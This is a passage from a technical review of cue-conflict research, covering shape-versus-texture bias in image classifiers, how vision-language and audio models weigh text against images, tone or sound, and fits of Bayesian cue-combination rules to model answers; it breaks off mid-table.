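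An untrained ResNet-50 also appeared to prefer shape, perhaps because two identical outlines in the same position share many pixels, so the shape preference called for cautious interpretation. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects around the frame, the trained models still favoured shape. The preference was weaker with unfamiliar shapes and textures, and some models favoured texture when the objects were large.

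The original study had included a related control with texture-filled silhouettes on a white background. The CNNs had a weaker texture bias on these images too, so part of the original effect comes from the amount of texture in the picture. However, people saw the same textured backgrounds as the networks and still followed shape, so the backgrounds cannot explain the whole difference between them.

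### Asking a model to look at the shape

With a vision-language model, an experimenter can also change the result by telling the model what to attend to. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the original conflict images to models from 2023 and early 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They asked each model either to choose one of the 16 categories or to describe the picture briefly.

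On the multiple-choice question, shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8%, far above the original ResNet-50 and far below people. Much of the difference from ResNet-50 probably comes from the image encoder, often a version of CLIP. One such encoder scored about 60% by itself. The team compared 11 vision-language models with their own encoders and found that adding a language model didn't consistently favour shape. The changes in shape bias ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points, and only four of the 11 were statistically significant, two in each direction.

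The language model did make the decisions one-sided. In the three models whose answer probabilities the team examined, almost all the probability went to a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the top two answers on only 17.7% of the images, so the decision was rarely a close choice between the two cues that a small change could reverse.

Prompts could still change some answers. Instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image" had little effect, perhaps because the models already tended towards shape. Asking about texture usually changed more answers. The team then used another language model to write prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, this search found prompts that gave shape biases ranging from 49% to 72%, with little change in the share of answers that matched either cue. The search used the test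 images, so these prompts may not work as well on new ones.

People are also hard to redirect. In the original study, a separate group of ten people was told to ignore the shape and report the texture. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the group's shape bias fell only to about 70%, whereas an observer who followed the instruction perfectly would score zero. An explicit instruction, like a neutral question, can therefore leave the default preference largely in place.

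Some newer models have also done poorly on tests of shape. Lu and colleagues showed the hidden-shape pictures to three models from 2024 and early 2025 and explicitly asked them to find the shape. GPT-4o named it in 15% of the pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%. The much smaller network trained on the developmental schedule scored well above all three. This test differs from the original one because a hidden outline may be hard to detect, even for a model that would follow the outline once it detected it.

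### Faults in the images and in the score

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores on the standard benchmark depend on the quality of the images and how researchers count the answers, as well as on the network's preference.

Their first criticism is that the images don't fully separate shape from texture. They compared networks' accuracy on the style-transferred images with their accuracy on silhouettes and line drawings, category by category. Accuracy on the stylised shapes tracked accuracy on line drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that style transfer preserves edges better than overall form. Accuracy on the stylised textures was also related to accuracy on shape. This is unsurprising when a "bottle texture" consists of bottles, because a network that answers "bottle" to a bear covered in little bottles may have recognised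 the shape of a bottle.

The shapes are also easier to recognize than the textures. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both categories in each image, they named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters beyond chance and equals 1 when they always agree, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may have answered by shape partly because they couldn't identify the texture.

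By a rough calculation, unequal legibility could create a large apparent shape bias even in someone with no preference. Suppose an observer can read each cue as often as those 22 people could, independently of the other, and picks one at random when both are readable. The observer would answer by shape on 0.78 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.78 × 0.42 = 62% of images and by texture on 0.42 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.78 × 0.42 = 26%, a shape bias of 71%. That is well below the 96% that people showed, though they saw the images under different conditions from the 22.

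The restricted list of answers creates another problem. If a network's first three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and the list omits rabbits, its answer is scored as "cat". Kim and colleagues found that a group of ImageNet-trained CNNs identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% when they could give any answer, but in 20% and 30% when the list was restricted. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one. The restriction thus made the networks look much better at recognising shape, and probably made the original texture bias look smaller than it was. The short list did allow a comparison with people, who also chose from 16 categories.

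Finally, the ratio does not show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. In the results of Hermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on category labels. Its score was higher mainly because it was worse at recognising texture, which it identified in 29.8% of images, compared with 48.2% for the other network. It identified shape only slightly more often, in 14.2% of images compared with 13.5%.

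### A replacement that separates the cues

Kim and colleagues propose a new test, REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black. For the texture images, the researchers cut patches from inside an object and rearranged them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures in the samples they saw. Their agreement was also higher than on the old images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

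The new score uses the network's full list of categories and gives partial credit. If the correct category is the network's first guess, the image scores 1, if it is second the image scores 1/2, and if it is hundredth 1/100. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. The shape preference is then

shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

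This ratio has the same weakness as the old one, so the improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities beside it.

REFINED-BIAS changes several conclusions from the old test. It gives a standard ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49, close to even, compared with 0.77 on the old test. The old test showed a large move towards shape after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to fool it. REFINED-BIAS finds no significant change in preference after this training, and no improvement in sensitivity to either shape or texture. It does find a significant shift in networks trained on images designed to favour shape, which the old test did not.

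The researchers also reconsidered whether shape bias rises with accuracy. On the old benchmark, the more accurate models leaned towards texture among ResNet-50s with different training, but towards shape among different designs with the same training. With REFINED-BIAS, shape preference rises with accuracy in both comparisons. Among the differently trained ResNet-50s, sensitivity to both cues also rises with accuracy, which fits the idea that a good classifier uses whatever cues are available.

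However, each REFINED-BIAS image contains only one cue, so the cues never conflict. The test measures how well a network can recognize shape and texture separately, and its "preference" score compares the two. A network that recognized both perfectly would score 0.5, even if it followed texture every time the two disagreed. The shape and texture images also come from different categories, so a difference in sensitivity may partly reflect how hard the categories are. ResNet-50's score of 0.49 is therefore consistent with the finding that it follows texture in conflict images, but it suggests that poor shape recognition does not fully explain why.

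The evidence that the new test is more accurate also depends on what Kim and colleagues expected training methods to do. They judged each test by whether its results matched those expectations, such as that adversarial training would have no effect on preference. If that expectation is wrong, the old test's result may be correct.

### Taking one cue away

Another approach is to damage one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues did this with 800 photographs in 16 categories in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall arrangement, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up many of the parts. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces while preserving most edges. Twenty people took the same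 test, choosing from written category names because icons could remind them of shapes.

The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
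| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. They also found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

Suppression and conflict can disagree about the same network because they measure different things. Imagine a network that needs 1.5 units of evidence to recognise a cat. In an ordinary photograph, the shape supplies 2 units and the fur supplies 1. Removing the fur leaves 2 units, and the network still answers correctly. Removing the shape leaves 1, and it fails. Suppression therefore shows that the network depends on shape. Now style transfer covers the whole picture in elephant skin, which supplies 3 units for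 "elephant" against 2 for "cat", and the network answers "elephant". The network has used the same rule throughout, but the conflict image contained more texture than an ordinary photograph does. (Separating the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it requires a fitted model, which a later section describes.)

The amount of damage also matters. If a 6 by 6 shuffle destroys more useful information than a smoothing filter, accuracy will fall further even in a network that uses both cues equally. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

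damage = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

so an alteration that leaves the categories as easy to separate as before scores zero. They then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they depended more on texture.

This reverses the earlier conclusion, but Jiang and colleagues did more than match the damage. They also replaced the shuffled squares with a smooth warp, and the edge-preserving filter from the main human comparison with an ordinary Gaussian blur. On the scale that Burgert and colleagues used to check their alterations, that blur left 66% of the shape information intact, compared with 80% for the edge-preserving filter. Some of the accuracy lost to blurring may therefore have come from damage to shape. The hand-designed measurements may also miss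 information that a trained network uses. Applying the damage scale to the original shuffle and filter would show how much of the reversal comes from the matching.

Some of the disagreement is about how to define shape and texture. Shuffling small squares of an image destroys a dog's ear, but it also breaks up any pattern of fur larger than a square. Burgert and colleagues count this as a loss of local shape, whereas Geirhos and colleagues would count a repeated small shape as texture. Both descriptions fit a network that recognises objects from medium-sized fragments and makes little use of how those fragments are arranged.

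### What the original result still supports

In the original experiment, CNNs with standard ImageNet training mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, while people who saw the same pictures mostly followed shape. The textured backgrounds and the unequal legibility of the cues exaggerated this gap, and the icons may have too, but none of the later studies shows that these faults explain all of it. Consistent with the gap, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy by about 20% for the basic ResNet-50 and about 2% for people, although that network was also more fragile than people under every other alteration.

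Changes in training can move the same network to either side of 50%, so the result does not show that convolution causes texture bias. It also does not establish which cue a CNN depends on in an ordinary photograph, where a cat has cat fur and the fur stops at its outline. The two suppression studies tested this directly and reached opposite conclusions.

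## Text against image, sound and stored knowledge

Text and images are easier to separate than shape and texture, which are hard to change independently because they share a picture. An experimenter can rewrite a passage of text without changing the image, or remove the passage and test the image alone. Most conflict experiments on vision-language models therefore combine a question with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another.

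### Making the questions

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) took existing questions about photographs, scanned documents and mathematical figures. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each question with its correct answer and asked it to write two short descriptions, one that would lead a reader who couldn't see the image to the correct answer and one that would lead that reader to a wrong answer. They used unrelated Wikipedia articles as a third kind of text. They also warned the tested models in the prompts that the text might contain errors.

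The group then gave three models the passages for the photographs without the images. The models answered correctly 84 to 90% of the time from the helpful descriptions and 16 to 19% from the misleading ones. With only an unrelated article, they were right 19 to 35% of the time. Their default guesses often matched the photographs, probably because photographs tend to show ordinary things, while the misleading passages have to support something invented. Items made this way give the image a small advantage before the model uses any evidence.

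Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) screened items more strictly for the MC² benchmark, introduced in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model*. They used language models to write passages that matched the photographed scene except for the fact being asked about. They kept an item only if several basic vision-language models could answer it from either the image or the text alone, and human annotators then checked it. The benchmark has 2,000 two-choice questions on topics such as colour, counting and sports. The model answers each question twice, with the options in opposite orders. If it picks the same letter both times, its response counts for neither channel.

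### Blind faith in text, with exceptions

Deng and colleagues looked only at items on which a model gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the passage alone. With both present, they calculated

text preference ratio = n_text / (n_text + n_image)

where n_text counts the answers that match the passage-only answer and n_image those that match the image-only answer. The table shows the ratio for misleading passages in seven of the ten models.

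| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 68% | 83% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% |

The researchers called the pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose accuracy on the photographs fell from 79% to 29% when they added misleading passages, but not Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2-VL-7B is harder to classify because its ratio on photographs was only 29%, yet its accuracy fell from 86% to 51%. Some of its errors were probably answers that matched neither source, which the ratio excludes, as shape bias does.

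Deng and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the preference for text, based on training data. If a model learns from N text-only examples and M examples with images, their upper bound on its error with images includes a term proportional to N / (N + M), which grows with the share of text-only examples. But a bound on error doesn't determine which channel a model will follow when two disagree, so the argument makes a preference for text plausible but doesn't prove it.

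A small amount of further training can change the preference. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, which included helpful, misleading and irrelevant passages, LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 71% of the photograph questions correctly despite misleading text. Its accuracy with helpful text fell from 92% to 88%, so it also relied slightly less on helpful passages.

On MC², too, most of the 18 models followed the text more often than the image. LLaVA-1.5-13B followed the text on 81% of items and the image on 14%. A few models followed the image more often, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which followed the image on 52% of items and the text on 35%. GPT-4o mini had nearly the same averages as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it followed the image on 94% of sports questions and only 19% of counting questions. All the models had scored above 95% with either channel alone. Such an easy two-choice test shows that a model can read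 both channels, but it can hide large differences in how clearly the model reads them.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, published single-channel and conflict results for four open-weight models side by side.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from image alone | 85% | 84% | 87% | 83% |
| Matches passage, from passage alone | 88% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
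| Correct when both agree | 95% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Follows image in conflict | 47% | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| Follows passage in conflict | 42% | 55% | 55% | 57% |

Three of the models favoured the text, although they could read both channels about equally well. In the row for agreeing inputs, all four models did better with both channels than with either one, which suggests that both contribute when they agree. But a model could get this result without combining the two on any single item, by using the passage only where the image was unclear to it. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the passage-only scores come from the conflicting passages, which Pan and colleagues rewrote for the agreeing condition.

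They then blurred the images for Qwen3-VL-8B. At the strongest blur, the model still answered 65% of questions correctly from the image alone. But when the image and passage conflicted, it followed the image on only 3% of items, down from 47% without blur, and followed the passage on 85%. A moderate blur lowered image-only accuracy to 77% and image-following to 14%.

So steep a change need not be a mistake. Suppose the image gives the right answer 77% of the time and the passage 88% of the time, with independent errors and two equally likely answers. When they disagree, the odds favour the passage by about two to one, and an observer trying to be right as often as possible would choose it every time. However, the passage-only score measures how often the model reads the passage as intended. It doesn't measure how often the passage is true, and in this benchmark the conflicting passage is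 false by design. (The next section describes a model that separates the strength of each channel's evidence from the weight it receives, which helps to reconcile these results.)

### The same models under other procedures

Pan and colleagues ran their models on three other conflict benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that followed the image, then the percentage that followed the text.

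| Model | MMCD | MC² | CLASH | CorrelationQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93 / 7 | 47 / 42 | 67 / 28 | 20 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 / 93 | 33 / 55 | 51 / 45 | 22 / 47 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 98 / 2 | 33 / 55 | 46 / 50 | 18 / 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 37 / 63 | 30 / 57 | 62 / 33 | 18 / 49 |

Every model favoured the image on at least one benchmark and the text on another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B even gave opposite results on the same benchmark, MC², favouring the image when Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested it and the text when Pan and colleagues did. Its single-channel scores also differed, at over 95% in the first study and 84 to 87% in the second, so the two groups probably asked or scored the questions differently.

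Experiments differ in the order they present the evidence, and this can affect which source a model follows. *Same evidence, different judgments*, from September 2026, swapped only the two sources, keeping the instruction first and the question last. It tested three vision models and three speech models on two datasets each. In all 12 combinations, models followed the image or recording more often when it came after the passage, by 10 to 28 percentage points. On one dataset, Idefics3-8B followed the photograph on 67% of items when it came before the passage and 95% when it came after. Swapping the order had much less effect when the passage was unrelated to the image or recording, so order matters mainly when the sources conflict.

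Deng and colleagues reported the opposite for Phi-3.5, which followed the text more when the image came last. But their design swapped the image with a block that contained the task instructions and the warning about errors as well as the text. *Same evidence, different judgments* tried this design on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 807 questions. Moving the image to the end lowered the share of image answers by 28.6 percentage points. When the instructions and warning stayed at the front, the same move raised the share by 9.5 points, so their position had reversed the apparent effect of order.

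Even so, the later source doesn't always gain influence. In the computer-screen test described earlier, gpt-5.4 followed the page structure less often when it came after the screenshot.

The effect of telling a model which channel to use varies just as much. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio fell only from 16.8% to 14.2% when the instruction changed from "focus on the text" to "focus on the image". In the tests by Pan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B followed the image on 61% of MC² items when told to use the image and 25% when told to use the text. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was much less responsive on MMCD, where it still followed the image on 86% of items when told to use the text.

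Asking the models to reason step by step, without naming a channel, reversed two of the MMCD results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the image on 79% of items instead of 7%, and Qwen3-VL-8B on 38% instead of 93%. Since a request for reasoning can reverse these preferences, they are unlikely to be fixed properties of the models.

When the instruction names a channel, following the other one is a mistake, not just a preference. *Same evidence, different judgments* told the models to answer from the attachment. On SLURP, a set of spoken commands, Qwen2-Audio-7B answered 89% of questions correctly from the recording alone. When conflicting text followed the recording, it gave the recording's answer on only 6%.

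A fair measurement therefore has to balance more than the two sources. Each source should come first on half the trials, while the instruction stays in one place. Each answer should appear equally often under each option letter, because some models tend to choose a particular letter when uncertain. MC² discards inconsistent pairs of responses, whereas *Same evidence, different judgments* averages over the two arrangements. A model that always chose "A" would therefore give no usable answers under the first rule and appear evenly split under the second. Ideally, each answer would also appear equally often in the image and in the passage, so that a plausible guess doesn't always count for the same channel. This is harder because it requires editing the images as well as the text.

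### Whether the model notices the conflict

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian would mention contradictions in their inputs. For each of 500 questions about photographs, they made three versions of a conflict: two contradictory descriptions, two contradictory pictures, or a picture and a contradictory description. GPT-4o judged whether each response mentioned a conflict.

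Models reported the conflict about 90% of the time when both pieces of evidence were in the same channel, but as little as 3% of the time when one was an image and the other text. Poor vision doesn't explain the drop, because the models reported conflicts between two images about as readily as conflicts between two texts. The image pairs may have been easy, though, because an image generator made the second image from a description, so the two could differ in many ways besides the fact in question.

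A test with news paragraphs about invented events avoids that problem. Models reported contradictions up to five times as often when both paragraphs were in English, or both in Chinese, as when there was one in each language. The models seem to have trouble comparing evidence in different forms, rather than reading either form.

The standard prompt didn't ask the models to look for conflicts, so a low rate could mean that they noticed the mismatch and didn't mention it. The researchers therefore told the models to report any conflict, and then asked them whether the two sources would give the same answer. Both prompts raised the rates, but conflicts across channels remained harder to detect. The models had thus noticed some of the conflicts they originally left out, but missed others because they didn't compare the sources.

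The meaning of a preference rate depends on whether the model detected the conflict. Suppose two models both answer "cat", but one never compares the note with the photograph, while the other detects the disagreement and treats the note as more trustworthy. Information about the note's author should affect the second model's answer much more. A user could also ask the second model to flag disagreements, which the first does not detect.

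The second model may switch procedures when it detects a mismatch, like the imagined traffic-light model, so its conflict trials may not show how it handles ordinary inputs. The first model doesn't notice the conflict and has no reason to switch. Its trials are therefore better evidence about its normal behaviour, although failing to notice the conflict is a worse sign for its reliability.

### Tone of voice against words

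Speech carries both words and tone, and the two can disagree. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example of an angry speaker who says, "Well done—now we're both trapped." A system that relies on the words is likely to label the speaker happy. In an item from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), the speaker sarcastically calls a party fantastic, and the model labels the emotion as excitement. The paper describes the tone of that line as ridicule in one place and anger in another, so even test designers can find it hard to assign one correct label. Sarcasm is also awkward to use as a cue conflict, because a listener needs both the cheerful words and the sour tone to understand it.

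Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used a more controlled set of recordings, in which speakers read the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They asked three audio-language models to describe the tone and sorted the descriptions into categories. They then calculated

word share = I(tone, words) / (I(tone, words) + I(tone, style))

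Here "tone" is the model's answer, and I is normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. The share was 97.7% for Qwen2-Audio, 84.4% for Chroma-4B and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of the whispered recordings as whispers, and Qwen2-Audio recognised 1%. For the sentence "Go to hell!", Chroma-4B answered "angry" in all seven styles.

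These percentages exaggerate the influence of words, because the recordings contain many different sentences but only seven styles. When Koduru and colleagues grouped the sentences into seven sets, the gap between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni remained. Despite the 97.7% figure, the voice still affected Qwen2-Audio's answers. The model gave the same tone for all seven readings of only 31% of the sentences. For the rest, at least one change of voice changed its answer, though often not to the right one.

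The missing information had reached the models. A simple classifier identified the style from their audio encoders' internal activity 82 to 85% of the time, whereas the models' own answers were right 20 to 54% of the time. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its training, which included producing speech as well as text. That is plausible because information about tone is useful for producing speech, but comparing so few finished models can't isolate the cause.

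### Sound against sight

A listener can recognise a dog by its bark and judge its direction from differences in the sound reaching each ear. In *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight*, Jia, Xie and colleagues (2025) separated these two cues by playing animal, vehicle and other sounds from chosen positions in photographs. In the conflict condition, a bark might come from the position of a cat while a dog appeared elsewhere in the picture. Fifteen people wearing headphones clicked where the sound seemed to come from, and the researchers gave similar trials to specialised sound-localisation models.

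People became less accurate under conflict but stayed well above chance. IS3, the best of the existing models, fell to near chance. IS3 received both ears' signals averaged into one, which removed the difference between them and left almost no information about direction. In the single-channel control, with a blank picture, it also performed at chance. Its failure under conflict therefore can't show that it relies more on sight than on sound, although the researchers conclude that AI models rely too heavily on vision.

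The group also retrained IS3 on two-channel sound. This version did better under conflict than the original but, like the original, was at chance with a blank picture. It did worse when a silent dog was visible elsewhere than when the picture contained no dog. This is the clearest sign of visual influence, because it shows that a matching animal in the picture drew the model's answers away from the sound.

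The retrained model could use a sound to work out what kind of object to look for, but it was poor at using the sound to locate its source. In pictures with several animals of the same kind, it pointed to the right kind of object 90% of the time when the objects were medium-sized, but to the individual making the sound only 14% of the time. A random click would have found that individual 9% of the time. People scored 99% and 64% on the same two measures.

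### Three or more channels

*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 items, each combining a short sentence, a picture and a sound from different categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. The question asked what the item was "mainly about", and each of the three answers matched a different channel.

Eight of the ten models followed the image on more than half of the items, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest at 82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image on 72% and the text on only 7%. The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, followed the text on 52%. No model followed the sound on more than about a fifth of the items. A low rate could mean either that a model ignores sounds or that it can't identify them. The question may also favour pictures, because a photograph can seem more like the main subject than a brief sentence does.

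When the group removed the sound, all ten models followed the image more often than the text, including the two that had favoured the text. Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 had chosen the sound on only 1% of the three-way items, yet removing it still affected the model's choice between image and text. The cause could be the missing sound or the missing answer option that went with it. Either way, a ranking of three channels isn't a safe basis for predicting which of two a model will follow.

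Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) built *C3PO*, a benchmark of more than 3,300 items that combine video, audio, images and text in conflicts that have a correct resolution. The text is mostly the question, so the main conflict is between the other channels. People answered 89% of the items correctly, compared with 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, and 44% for Qwen3-Omni, the best open-weight model. Gemini may have had an advantage because an earlier Gemini model wrote the items. In 86 to 95% of failures, models followed one channel and ignored the others.

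Adding a channel can make a conflict easier to settle. On conflicts between video and audio, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 12%. On a set that also included still images, they scored 86% and 66%. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the image acts as a tie-breaker, but the two sets also pose different problems. In the easiest type of item, which includes an image, a speaker says outright that part of the evidence is only illustrative. In the hardest, which has no image, a confident voice gives the wrong cause for an event that the video shows plainly. The spoken warning could account for much of the difference in scores. A direct test would compare the same items with and without the image.

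### What the model already knows

An image can also conflict with what a model learned in training. Training text often describes bananas as yellow, so a photograph of a purple banana conflicts with the model's stored knowledge even without an accompanying passage. This resembles a conflict between input channels, but the experimenter can't remove the stored knowledge to test the image alone.

Xie and Alanwar tried to avoid this problem in their second experiment, which used the same six vision-language models as the ruled-line test. They recoloured objects in photographs to produce images such as purple bananas and green stop signs, and drew a box around each object. They then asked two questions about the same picture. One was "What color is the banana inside the box?" The other replaced "banana" with "object", which removed the word associated with yellow. For comparison, they asked the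 same pair of questions about cars, cups and other things with no usual colour.

The models mostly followed the image, reporting the altered colour 64 to 79% of the time on clear pictures. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09, and the effect was statistically clear in five of the six models. Naming a car or a cup left the probability of the correct colour unchanged or raised it by up to 0.09, so the drop for bananas and stop signs isn't a general effect of using a more specific noun.

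Xie and Alanwar also removed colour from the photographs in steps. As the colour faded, the drop in probability from naming the object stayed about the same in absolute terms, at 0.02 to 0.09. As a share of the remaining probability, it grew from 6–12% on clear pictures to 10–36% at the fourth level of fading, in every model except InternVL3.5-8B. This growth fits the idea that prior knowledge counts for more when the evidence is weak. But a constant drop is also a larger share of a smaller probability, so the proportional figures don't establish that the word gained influence.

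The contrast probably understates the effect of stored knowledge. A purple banana still has the shape of a banana, so a model that recognises it may use the association with yellow even when the question mentions only an "object". The experiment measures only what the noun adds to any stored knowledge the picture has already activated.

The researchers had hoped to compare the models with an ideal observer, as studies of human perception do. They took each model's answer to "What color is a banana?" as its prior expectation and its answer to the "object" question as the visual evidence. For an ideal observer, multiplying the two, colour by colour, should predict the answer when the question names the banana.

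Xie and Alanwar checked the method on objects with no usual colour, where the prior should make no difference. The predictions missed the observed probabilities by as much as 0.32, several times the effect they wanted to explain. Measuring the visual evidence from a patch of the object's surface didn't fix the problem. One possible cause is that a model may answer "What color is a car?" confidently even though cars have no usual colour, which would give the calculation a strong prior where there should be none. They therefore reported only the difference between the two questions. Their experiment shows that the word "banana" pulls answers away from the colour in the picture, but not whether the pull is stronger than it should be.

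## Fitting a combination rule to a model's answers

A preference rate does not distinguish between two reasons a model might follow text over an image. The text may be stronger evidence, as when a plain sentence competes with a blurred photograph, or the model may weight text more heavily than an equally strong image. A sharper photograph could change the answer in the first case but might not in the second. To separate the two, researchers measure how the model responds to each channel alone, then fit a rule that predicts its response to both together.

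### When the answer is a number

Methods from human perception research apply most directly when a model's answers are numbers. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models a set of estimation tasks called BayesBench. Three of the four tasks used both images and text: estimating a marker's position on a line, the ratio of two lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path.

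The image and the text in BayesBench describe the same value, so the weights are estimated from the model's own errors. Suppose a model estimates 0.46 from the image alone, 0.52 from the text alone and 0.50 from both. The combined estimate lies two-thirds of the way from the image estimate to the text estimate, which suggests a text weight of 0.67. A regression over many trials gives an average weight. This approach avoids the worry that a conflict changes the model's procedure, but it works only if the model tends to repeat its single-channel errors when it has both channels.

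Ma and colleagues also tested whether models respond sensibly to uncertainty. Each model could see its earlier trials, so it could learn the usual range of values and use that range as a prior. For an ideal observer,

weight on the prior = prior reliability / (prior reliability + measurement reliability)

The researchers made five changes to each task that should raise a model's weight on the prior, such as blurring the image or showing more earlier trials. For each change, a model scored +1 if the weight rose or stayed the same and −1 if it fell. It scored 0 if the weight exceeded 0.9, because it was then almost ignoring the current trial. Across three tasks, this Bayesian Consistency Score can range from −15 to 15. The published task scores add up to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini, 10.9 for Llama-4 Maverick and 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

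The score counts the direction of each change but not its size. It also partly rewards following instructions, because one of the five changes was a prompt telling the model to behave like a Bayesian observer. It doesn't measure how a model weights the image against the text, which GPT-5 Mini did badly despite having the highest score.

On the path task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 with the text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. For these errors, the reliability rule gives the image a weight of only about 0.0025. Ma and colleagues found that the image nonetheless affected the model's answers when it had both. A modest error in the weights usually reduces precision only slightly, but here an image weight of 0.1 would more than double the model's error, from 0.01 to about 0.022.

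GPT-5 Mini was also the only model whose step-by-step reasoning the researchers could not switch off, which probably explains its nearly perfect score on the text. It may have calculated less carefully when it also had a picture. If so, it changed its procedure, and a fitted weight would describe what went wrong poorly.

Llama-4 Maverick instead did better than the ideal. Its error with both channels was lower than that of the best reliability-weighted average of its two single-channel answers. It must have used information from the pair that neither separate answer contained, perhaps because the text helped it read the picture. A model that can use one channel to interpret the other can therefore outperform the usual ideal observer.

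### The ruled line

Xie and Alanwar varied the quality of both channels in their ruled-line experiment of September 2026. The image showed a red marker on a line from 0 to 1, at six levels of visual noise, from a sharp dot to a wide, speckled blob. The sentence gave the marker's position at six levels of precision, from an exact value to a range 0.5 wide. They ran 250 trials for each of the 36 combinations, and the text value differed from the image value by up to 0.10.

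For each combination, they regressed the model's answer on the image value and the midpoint of the stated range. The coefficient of the image value is the image's weight. They then used the model's errors on single-channel trials to calculate the weight an ideal observer would give the image. Finally, they plotted the 36 measured weights against the ideal ones. A slope of 1 means the model's weights change as much as they should when reliability changes, and a slope of 0 means they don't change at all.

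Xie and Alanwar calculated the ideal in two ways. The simpler one treats the stated range as a bell curve around its midpoint, which pulls answers towards the midpoint. The second follows the literal meaning of "between 0.4 and 0.6", treating every value in the range as equally likely and ruling out values outside it. Under this second ideal, an observer who can clearly see the marker at 0.57 should answer 0.57. All six models do worse against the second ideal than against the first.

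| Model | Slope, range as bell curve | Slope, range as stated | Slope, range as stated, with no instruction to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
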